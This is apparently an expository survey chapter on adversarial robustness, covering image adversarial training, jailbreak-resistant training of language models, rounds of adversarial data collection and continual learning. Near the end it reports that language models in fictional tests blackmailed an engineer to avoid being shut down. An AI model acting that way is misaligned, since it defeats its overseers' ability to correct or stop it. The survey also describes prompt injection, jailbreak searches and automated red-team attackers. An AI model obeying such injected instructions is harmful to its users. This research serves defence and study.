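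RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after these attacks. This figure is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, since the attacks may miss a change to an image that would fool it. The leaderboard lists 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% on the same test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The table shows the main steps toward this result.

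| Year | Training data and method | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training on the original images | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Generated images, a transformer network, longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

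Most of the gain came from data. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer on different mixtures of original and generated images. With only original images, it scored 77.16% on unaltered images and 56.85% on images altered by a 40-step gradient search, which is slightly easier to withstand than AutoAttack. With nine generated images for every original, it scored 94.40% and 73.77%. Larger networks and more training added less. Against AutoAttack, a larger network raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, three times as much training of the smaller network raised it to 72.52%, and a larger network with five times as much training reached 74.97%.

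CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures in 100 classes, is much harder. The same method classifies 82.45% of unaltered images and 44.07% of altered ones correctly.

ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the limit there is 4 instead of 8. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) pretrained a giant transformer on about five billion low-resolution samples from a web-scale collection. Their released network scores 83.9% on unaltered images and 71.0% on altered ones, beating the previous record on altered images by 11.4 points. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) raised that record to 71.54%.

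Scale alone probably won't make neural networks as robust as humans. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size, data quantity and data quality. Predicted robustness levels off near 90% on CIFAR-10, and reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

Part of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best network. They judged 727 to be invalid, because the picture no longer showed its labelled class clearly or now showed a different one. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the altered images would be about 90%. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to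 79.49%. These figures are rough, because all three people belonged to the research team. Preliminary results suggested that the search used in training also sometimes produces invalid images, such as a horse altered to look like a deer but still labelled "horse". Such an image is a labelling error rather than a counterexample.

### Accuracy on unaltered inputs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The robust networks lost on average 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, all under the usual limits on pixel changes. Only two robust networks beat their counterparts, by 0.4 points each. About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss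 on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

These averages include many older networks. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 average 93.65% on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

Whether the loss is worth it depends on how often attacks occur, as in the earlier example of disguised spam. Based on the figures in the table, the 2018 network makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. For the 2024 network, the threshold is about 1.5%. It would be about 7% if the 2024 network were compared with the best ordinary network, assuming that the latter also fails on every altered image.

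Developers can also adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness directly. A common method called TRADES trains a network to minimize the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus $\beta$ times a measure of how much the network's prediction changes when the image is altered. A larger $\beta$ should make the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, though, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered both accuracy on unaltered images, from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.22% to 70.69%. Another remedy combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Among such combinations on the leaderboard, the one with the highest robust accuracy gets 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% on altered ones.

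The experiment with generated images suggests that much of the loss in accuracy from adversarial training was due to a shortage of data. Extra images raised accuracy on both clean and adversarial images by about 17 points, which a trade-off between the two cannot explain.

### Robust overfitting

Large networks overfit more readily in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The network apparently memorizes the neighbourhoods of particular training images. Stopping training at the peak worked about as well as several more elaborate methods.

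To find the peak, the developer needs images that the network doesn't train on. In one widely copied recipe, the developer sets aside 1,024 of them, attacks them after every pass through the training data, and keeps the version of the network that classifies the attacked images best. Label smoothing, which trains the network to put slightly less than full probability on the correct class, also helps a little. It raised Wu and colleagues' robust accuracy from 70.52% to 71.07%.

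Fresh data works better than either. Wu and colleagues skipped early stopping to keep their procedure simple, and their network still reached 74.97% at the end of training on generated images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports that at ImageNet scale the loss began to oscillate during training and overfitting returned, and it proposes ways to reduce this.

Training on a larger data set takes a lot of computation because every image needs its own search. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step with ten search steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

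### Alterations of a different kind

The network often learns to resist little beyond the alterations it trains on. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a network trained on the output of one attack method can overfit to that method. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits kept 89% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, the limit used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that limit.

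Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network against small changes to all pixels. It scores 71.0% on such changes and 70.4% when the limit applies to the overall distance between the original and altered images. The score falls to 46.7% when the limit applies to the sum of all the pixel changes, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. The three limits may not be equally demanding, so this drop is only a rough measure of poor transfer.

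Defences that did well on a fixed set of tests have often done worse when someone adapted the tests to them. On RobustBench, for example, one network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an adapted test.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They repeatedly started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned at least 90% probability to a class such as "cat". This gave them a sample of the images that the network confidently classes as cats. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and for an ordinary network these samples varied in about 3,060 of them, while real pictures of one class vary in only 10 to 20. The "cat" region therefore extends in nearly every direction, and almost any picture of a dog lies close to it. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a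 random point to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust were far from the human figure. If this account is right, adversarial training clears the space immediately around the training images and leaves most of the region untouched. The correlation fits the account but doesn't prove it, because adversarial training might lower the dimension as a side effect.

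### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of words, which an attacker can't change by a small amount. But the model converts each word to a list of numbers, which a gradient search can alter slightly. In continuous adversarial training, the search alters the numbers that represent a harmful request until the model becomes more likely to comply. The developer then updates the weights to make compliance less likely and refusal more likely. Another term in the training loss penalizes departures from the original model's answers to ordinary questions. Latent adversarial training is similar but alters the model's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute.

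In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They tested each trained model on 100 kinds of harmful request with five types of attack, and counted an attack as successful if an automated judge scored the model's answer as harmful. They measured usefulness with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

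| Training | Harmful requests on which some attack succeeded | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Altered inputs | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Altered activations | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Altered inputs plus attack texts | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Generated requests, not altered | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| Generated requests, altered | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

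Training on altered inputs cut the success rates of four of the five attack types from between 30% and 99% to at most 13%. The fifth type still succeeded on 88% of requests, because it produces natural-looking text unlike anything in the training set. Hu and colleagues conclude that earlier methods searched thoroughly around each training request but had too few requests, a shortage that image researchers had also found.

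To address this, they had a second language model write 1,000 variants of each of 100 harmful requests. For each request, they kept the 16 variants that most reliably produced harmful answers from the original model and ran continuous adversarial training on them. On Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion weights, this method (the last row of the table) reduced the share of requests on which some attack succeeded from 100% to 18%. Training on altered inputs alone left it at 93%.

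The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the fifth attack type uses the same generator that wrote the method's training requests. The new method had therefore trained on the kind of attack that defeated the other methods, although on different requests. Against the other four attack types, it did about as well as training on altered inputs alone. The comparison shows that a developer can fix a known weakness, but it gives little evidence about how the method would handle a new kind of attack.

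Nearly all the loss in usefulness was on harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest scores fell by about 20 percentage points on Llama 3 and 28 on Qwen2.5, while MMLU scores hardly changed, so testing usefulness only with exams would miss most of the loss. Developers can regain some usefulness by giving up some protection. With settings that kept XSTest scores close to their original level, the new method was still about as robust as the earlier ones.

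Other papers from 2026 try to reduce the data or computation that adversarial training needs. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), standard latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce usefulness. Its own method trains the model on positive personality traits, without any harmful requests, and needs a thousandth as many examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that eight steps of this kind of training cut the success rate of six attacks by an average of 82% without reducing usefulness, which began to fall after about 30 steps. Its usefulness measures include a short version of MMLU, which may not detect excessive refusals, judging by Hu and colleagues' results. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation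 by training only a small add-on to the model's weights.

In one of their smaller experiments, Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 variants of each request that had worked best against the original model, and another on the 16 that had worked worst. When both models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the first resisted the fifth attack type on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. Training on a single successful variant of each request gave 46%, more than training on 16 unsuccessful ones. Both sets contained harmful requests with the same intended refusals, so the difference came from choosing examples on which the model had failed. Hu and colleagues chose these examples using the original model and did not choose new ones as the model changed.

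## Collecting a model's failures over many rounds

In adversarial data collection, people or other models write new examples that the current model gets wrong, and the search starts again after every retraining. A round has four steps:

1. Writers see the current model's predictions and try to produce examples that it gets wrong.
2. Other people check the labels of the apparent failures.
3. The developer adds the new examples to the training data and retrains the model.
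4. The retrained model goes to the writers, and the next round begins.

The loop resembles learning from equivalence queries, except that nobody can certify that a model has no errors left. Writers have more freedom than the adversary in adversarial training, because they can invent examples instead of slightly altering old ones. The loop probably comes closest to what Buchholz and Raidl asked for, since the data are new and problematic.

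### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues used an early version of this method in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They started with a filter for offensive messages, built on the language model BERT and trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid online workers then had two attempts at a time to write an offensive message that the filter would mark as safe. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 messages. For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to beat a filter.

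The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive messages a filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. The maximum is 100.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Messages written without a filter | Messages written to fool a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Plus 3,000 standard messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
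| Plus 3,000 adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original filter scored 0 because the writers kept only messages that had fooled it. On messages meant to fool a filter, training on the adversarial data scored about 26 points higher than training on the standard data, but it scored about 4 points lower on each of the other tests.

Workers found it harder to fool the filter each round, succeeding on average 4.56 times out of five in the first, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. They also changed their methods. About 18% of the standard messages contained profanity, compared with 1–3% of the adversarial ones, which used more negation and figures of speech.

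Then Dinan and colleagues let the workers reply within a conversation, and the average rose again to 2.89, although the workers now faced the filter from the third round. A remark that is harmless alone can be an insult as a reply, such as "reading the menu doesnt count" to someone who has just said that they love to read. The three rounds had made the filter better at judging single messages, but none of them had required it to use context.

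### Checking the apparent failures

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A writer added the statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

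An example counted as a confirmed failure only if at least two other people agreed with the writer's label. In the first round, apparent failures made up 29.7% of all the examples people wrote, and confirmed failures made up 18.3%. In the second round, these shares fell to 16.6% and 8.1%. The checkers therefore confirmed about 62% of the apparent failures in the first round and only 49% in the second. As with the mislabelled mail in the boosting example, a better model makes fewer real errors, so labelling mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent failures. The checking was worth the effort, because in the later rounds a model trained only on unconfirmed failures did no better than guessing.

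Nie and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples improve a model more than ordinary ones do. They trained the language model RoBERTa on two sets of about 943,000 examples each. One set came entirely from two standard collections, and in the other, adversarial examples replaced about a sixth of that data.

| Test | Standard data only | One sixth replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, round 1 | 48.0% | 73.3% |
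| Adversarial examples, round 2 | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial examples, round 3 | 31.1% | 40.5% |
| SNLI (standard) | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| MNLI (standard) | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Adding adversarial data did not hurt performance on the standard tests here, probably because five sixths of the training data were still standard. The gains were smaller in later rounds, and even the improved model was wrong on most examples from rounds two and three.

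### Assigning writers at random

For comparison, Nie and colleagues used standard collections that other researchers had built with different writers and instructions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed these differences with a randomized experiment. Each worker read the opening of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, try to fool a second model called ELECTRA, or write questions without seeing a model. All workers received the same base pay, and those trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

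The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of the same workers' questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The last came from the workers who saw no model. The table shows the share of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right.

| Training questions | Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | DROP | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
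|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 37.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, whatever the result | 21.3% | 38.1% | 65.4% | 43.3% |
| Written without a model | 12.8% | 24.4% | 66.4% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on the first two tests, which other researchers had collected by trying to fool models. Training on standard questions did better on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which are ordinary collections. The pattern was stronger when BERT itself was retrained, with standard questions significantly beating adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside tests, and by more than ten points on six.

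Training only on the questions that fooled BERT lowered performance on most tests, including several adversarial ones, probably because this filter narrows the data. BERT was good at questions about dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked fewer of them. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. A model trained only on its predecessor's failures gets few examples of what that predecessor did well, and it has no older training data to make up for this.

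Adding the 23,100 original training questions narrowed the gap, but not on every test. On the SearchQA test, BERT answered 11.3% of questions exactly right after training on the original questions alone. Adding standard questions raised this to 13.6%, while adding questions that BERT had answered wrongly lowered it to 8.7%.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. Many rounds on a broad task would have taken years, so they scaled the task down to ten passages from old books and ran 20 rounds of about a day each. Workers wrote statements that did or did not follow from a passage. One group saw no model, another always wrote against the original model, and a third wrote against a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round,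 and about 7,000 per group passed the checks.

The test was independent of all three groups. Eight researchers wrote about 1,000 statements on the same ten passages to cover many kinds of reasoning, without interacting with a model as they wrote. People labelled 93.2% of the statements correctly.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on standard data was the most accurate, but it then levelled off while the others kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. The model trained on data from the group that faced an unchanging model had an error rate between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, well below human accuracy. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, but buying more standard examples would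 have gained little once the model trained on them had levelled off.

The standard writers seem to have run out of ideas. The third group's statements were longer (12.1 words on average against 10.1), used more varied vocabulary and revealed less about the label. A model that saw only the statement, without the passage, guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time on the standard data and 69.7% of the time on the third group's.

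These findings are compatible with those of Kaushik and colleagues. Their workers faced one fixed model for a single round, and the training set of questions that had fooled BERT contained about three per passage. Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 statements per passage, and they also found that standard data worked better while the numbers were small. A model that has seen three questions on a passage probably learns more from typical ones, but by the seven-hundredth the typical ones are repetitions.

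The choice of test matters at least as much. Wallace and colleagues tested on the passages that the models had trained on, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested on other sources, such as biomedical questions and trivia. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside tests, the models from all three groups performed about as well as each other and as their starting model. Neither experiment found a general gain on unfamiliar material. Unlike Kaushik and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found no loss, perhaps because their starting model had already trained on large standard collections, while the main training sets of Kaushik and colleagues contained only newly collected questions.

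It is still unknown whether 20 rounds on thousands of passages would improve a model everywhere. The result on ten passages makes this plausible, but covering a broad task that densely would take an enormous amount of work.

### Data tied to one model

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) presented a public website for running such loops and replied to several objections. One is that writers may "overfit" on the model, chasing one weakness until the model loses an ability it had gained in an earlier round. The model then gains and loses abilities in cycles without improving overall. Another is that the data may depend too heavily on the model the writers faced.

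Nie and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this dependence. RoBERTa scored about 91% on standard tests and BERT about 86%. But after similar training, BERT did as well as RoBERTa or slightly better on the adversarial examples from rounds two and three, which writers had aimed at RoBERTa. BERT scored 49.0% to RoBERTa's 48.9% in round two, and 46.1% to 44.4% in round three, so the examples partly reflected RoBERTa's particular weaknesses.

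In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their own work as annotators. They wrote 100 questions against a model on the website and fooled it with 45. They noticed that it tended to give short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, and it named the ocean but not the island. They found many of their successful questions unnatural and probably not useful in practice. One annotator working alone needed about 26 minutes per successful question.

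The dependence is only partial. Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the data that their workers had aimed at RoBERTa. ALBERT reached 85.8% accuracy with the third group's data and 83.1% with standard data. That is about 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa.

Kiela and colleagues recommend mixing adversarial data with standard data, putting several different models in the loop, and testing each new model on all earlier rounds and the latest. Experiments so far support the mixing. Kiela and colleagues also report a four-round project on hate speech that began with 470,000 existing statements and added the writers' examples to them. The final model scored 94% on an independent set of diagnostic tests, better than the models the tests' designers had presented. The project had no comparison group of people writing examples without a model, so it's unclear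 how much of this result came from the adversarial examples.

### Why the loop can stall

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies an idealized version of the loop. It assumes that a perfect rule exists, that writers find all the errors of the current rule, and that training always returns a rule that errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the data it receives. Each round's data are a mixture, which can give equal weight to the original data and to the errors of every earlier rule.

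If $\varepsilon = 0$, each new rule is right wherever any earlier rule was wrong. No two rules then share an error, so a majority vote of three rules is always right.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1\%$. The original rule errs on at most 1% of inputs. Those errors make up half of the next mixture, so the second rule can get at most 2% of them wrong. Both rules are therefore wrong on at most 2% of 1% of inputs, or 0.02%. By the same reasoning, the third rule shares errors with the first on at most 0.03% of inputs and with the second on at most 0.06%. A majority vote of the three is wrong only where at least two of them are, so its error rate is at most 0.11%. In general, the vote's error rate is of order $\varepsilon^2$.

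Further rounds may not improve the model. If the mixture has 100 equal parts, a rule with 1% error on the mixture could get one whole part wrong, and so repeat every mistake of some early rule. Shirali and colleagues proved that for some problems the error never falls below order $\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the number of rounds or how the parts are weighted. In their simulations on two popular data sets, progress also stalled after a few rounds. If some labels are wrong, the loop does even worse, because the mixture fills up with mislabelled examples.

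This seems to conflict with the steady progress over 20 rounds in Wallace and colleagues' experiment. But a round in the theory reveals every error of the current model, while a real round reveals a few hundred, so one theoretical round may correspond to many real ones. The bound also concerns the worst case. A more direct lesson for practice is that the guarantee of order $\varepsilon^2$ applies to a vote among the models. Developers usually deploy only the latest model, which can be worse than its predecessors.

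Shirali and colleagues found that a more complex design gets below the barrier. The organizer runs several loops, combines the resulting models by vote, and starts another loop from the combined model. This reduces the error to order $\varepsilon^3$ but requires far more work from everyone involved.

### Writing problems for a model's weak points

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used models in place of the human writers. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical reasoning. It trained models with a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, and used those failed problems to guide which new ones to write.

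The researchers first trained a model on an existing problem set and recorded its accuracy on each problem. A problem counted as a weakness if accuracy never reached 50% and declined during training. A language model extracted the mathematical concepts behind these problems and combined them into new problems, writing more for the subjects in which the trained model failed most. Other models rated each new problem for accuracy and solvability. A strong reasoning model then attempted each problem several times, and the researchers discarded it if fewer than half of the answers agreed. They kept only problems that the model in training solved some of the time, for example on 25% to 75% of attempts.

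The second stage of training added about 40,000 new problems to the original set. The comparison models trained for the same number of steps on the original set alone. The new problems raised the average score on eight mathematics tests from 46.7% to 56.7% for a model with 7 billion weights. The gain was 7.7 points for a model with 32 billion weights and 2.5 points for one with 3 billion.

The 7-billion-weight model had only 12,000 original problems, so some of its gain may have come simply from having more problems. Still, the procedure deals sensibly with the two main difficulties of training on failures, because the repeated solving removes many wrong answers and the accuracy range removes problems that are still too hard. The model therefore trains on problems that resemble its failures but that it can sometimes solve.

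### Attackers trained alongside the model

The critic can also be a model that learns. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one language model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites harmful requests to get past the safeguards, and as defender, it responds to them. A separate model judges the outcome, and both roles learn from the result continuously rather than in separate rounds.

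An attacker trained against this changing defender produced 17.8% more diverse attacks than one trained against a fixed defender. A fixed defender rewards an attacker for repeating whatever works, much as BERT rewarded Kaushik and colleagues' workers for avoiding dates. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar difference between their fixed and updated models.

Companies now run such loops on products in use. A major target is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle in which an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that the company can fix them before criminals use them.

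By July 2026, OpenAI had built a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, by training it together with a varied group of defending models. The attacker is rewarded for causing a real failure and the defenders for resisting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5.

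A sixfold reduction could be a fall from 30% to 5% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and the difference matters a lot to a user whose agent reads thousands of pages. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because two successive models differ in more than their exposure to it. A model's success against GPT-Red is weaker evidence about how it would do against attackers who work differently.

OpenAI treats the problem as unsolved. For the GPT-5.6 models, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured in Nvidia A100 GPU equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. That is about 80 years on a single chip, and the company planned to continue the search after release. In its general guidance, OpenAI calls robustness to prompt injection "a hard, open problem".

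### Training on cases like the test

A company that finds a failure can generate thousands of similar cases and train on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this. Earlier tests had placed language models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by unethical means, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

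The researchers generated about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well and trained on them, but the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

This nearly eliminated the problem on the test that had revealed it. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which looks for misconduct in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the visible symptom and makes the remaining problem harder to detect. The effect resembles that of reusing a test set too often, although here the model never trained on the test cases themselves.

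A very different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. On the original tests, about 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that the model itself faced, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, the rate of unethical choices was 19%.

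Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the old conversations, without changing the requests, also reduced the misbehaviour substantially. The failures revealed the gap in the data, but training on broader data fixed more of the misbehaviour than training on copies of the failures did.

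Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas.

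## What a continuing stream does to a neural network

After a round of adversarial data collection, developers usually retrain on old and new examples together. Buchholz and Raidl instead suggest a constant stream, which would mean updating one network as examples arrive. Researchers call this continual learning. On a long or changing stream, a network tends to forget what it learned earlier and can become worse at learning anything new.

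### Steady and drifting sources

Suppose the stream is i.i.d., with a fixed distribution $P$. A network that takes one gradient step on each example and then discards it is an ordinary online learner. Because each example is new to the network, the gradient on it is, on average, the gradient of the network's expected loss on future data. This stops being true once the network sees a stored example again, which is how it can end up memorizing a sample. (The regret guarantees for gradient descent require a convex loss, so they don't cover neural networks.)

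A source drifts when $P$ changes over time. Suppose a learner estimates only the share of mail that is spam, and that share is 20% for the first 1,000 messages and 60% for the next 1,000. The average over all messages ends at 40%, which was never the true share. A learner that moves its estimate 1% of the way toward each new observation ends close to 60%, but it does so by forgetting old messages, whose influence halves every 69 messages. Its estimate also fluctuates by about 3 percentage points even when the true share is constant. If the share returns to 20%, the learner has to relearn it.

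Forgetting is therefore only a fault if the old situation can return or still exists alongside the new one.

### How new updates overwrite old behaviour

Suppose a filter has three weights, $i$ for each use of the word "invoice", $u$ for an unknown sender and $a$ for a sender in the accounts department. It adds up the weights that apply and marks the message as spam if the total is positive. Message A uses "invoice" twice, comes from an unknown sender and is spam. Message B uses it twice, comes from accounts and is harmless. Their scores are

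$$\text{A: } 2i + u, \qquad \text{B: } 2i + a,$$

and training should bring them to $1$ and $-1$.

All the weights start at zero. Training on A until its score reaches 1 gives $i = 0.4$ and $u = 0.2$, so the filter has mostly learned that invoices are spam. Message B now scores 0.8 and is a counterexample. Training on B until its score reaches $-1$ gives $i = -0.32$ and $a = -0.36$. The filter now gets B right, but A's score has dropped to $-0.44$, so the filter lets A through.

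The two messages don't conflict, because the weights $i = 0$, $u = 1$ and $a = -1$ fit both. But the loss on B doesn't depend on A's score, so its gradient changes the shared weight $i$ without regard to A. Nearly all the weights in a large network are shared in this way. Researchers call the resulting abrupt loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. With plain gradient descent, it never learned to play more than one.

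### Replay, penalties and separate modules

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the example, alternating between A and B leads to the weights that fit both. Replay needs more storage and computation as the number of tasks grows, because there is more old data to keep and replay.

A penalty on weight changes needs no old examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method, elastic weight consolidation, trains on task B with the loss

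$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(w_j - w^A_j)^2,$$

where $w^A$ holds the weights after task A, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_j$ estimates how much task A depends on weight $j$. For message A, the importance of $i$, $u$ and $a$ is 4, 1 and 0 (the squares of the inputs). The weight $a$ can therefore move freely, and it falls to $-1.8$ while the others stay put. If all three weights were equally important, the penalty would also hold back the change that B needs.

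| Training after A | Score of A (target 1) | Score of B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.44 | −1 |
| A and B alternately | 1 | −1 |
| B, all weights equally important, $\lambda = 4$ | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| B, weights protected by importance | 1 | −1 |

The penalty works perfectly here because B has a weight that A doesn't use. When a new task needs weights that the old one relies on, the network has to do worse on one of them. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these experiments in a paper with the same title and found much less forgetting but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

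Separate modules, such as an extra set of weights for each task, avoid overwriting altogether, but the model grows with every task and the system has to choose a module for each input. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) classifies continual learning problems partly by whether the system knows which task it faces. A network that learns the ten digits two at a time can fairly easily tell apart the two digits in a known pair, but telling all ten apart is much harder because it never saw, say, a 0 and a 7 in the same task. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* suggests that this harder problem may require replay.

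None of these methods is enough alone over a long sequence. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, without keeping old examples. After ordinary training on all the sets, the model could answer 1.2% of the questions, and the best single method raised this to 8.1%. A combination of methods reached 34.9%, though the model still lost about two thirds of the material. The combination had the model generate its own examples for replay, penalized changes to its predictions and to important weights, and merged a small add-on into the weights after each set.

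Less extreme sequences give better results. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied a naturally changing stream at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years and older ones stayed in use. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

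### Losing the ability to learn

Protecting old knowledge can make new knowledge harder to acquire. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) found that rehearsing old material raised a language model's retention of its first task from 19.3% to 84.8% after five later updates. But the model's recall of each new task just after training fell from 0.761 to 0.376 over the sequence.

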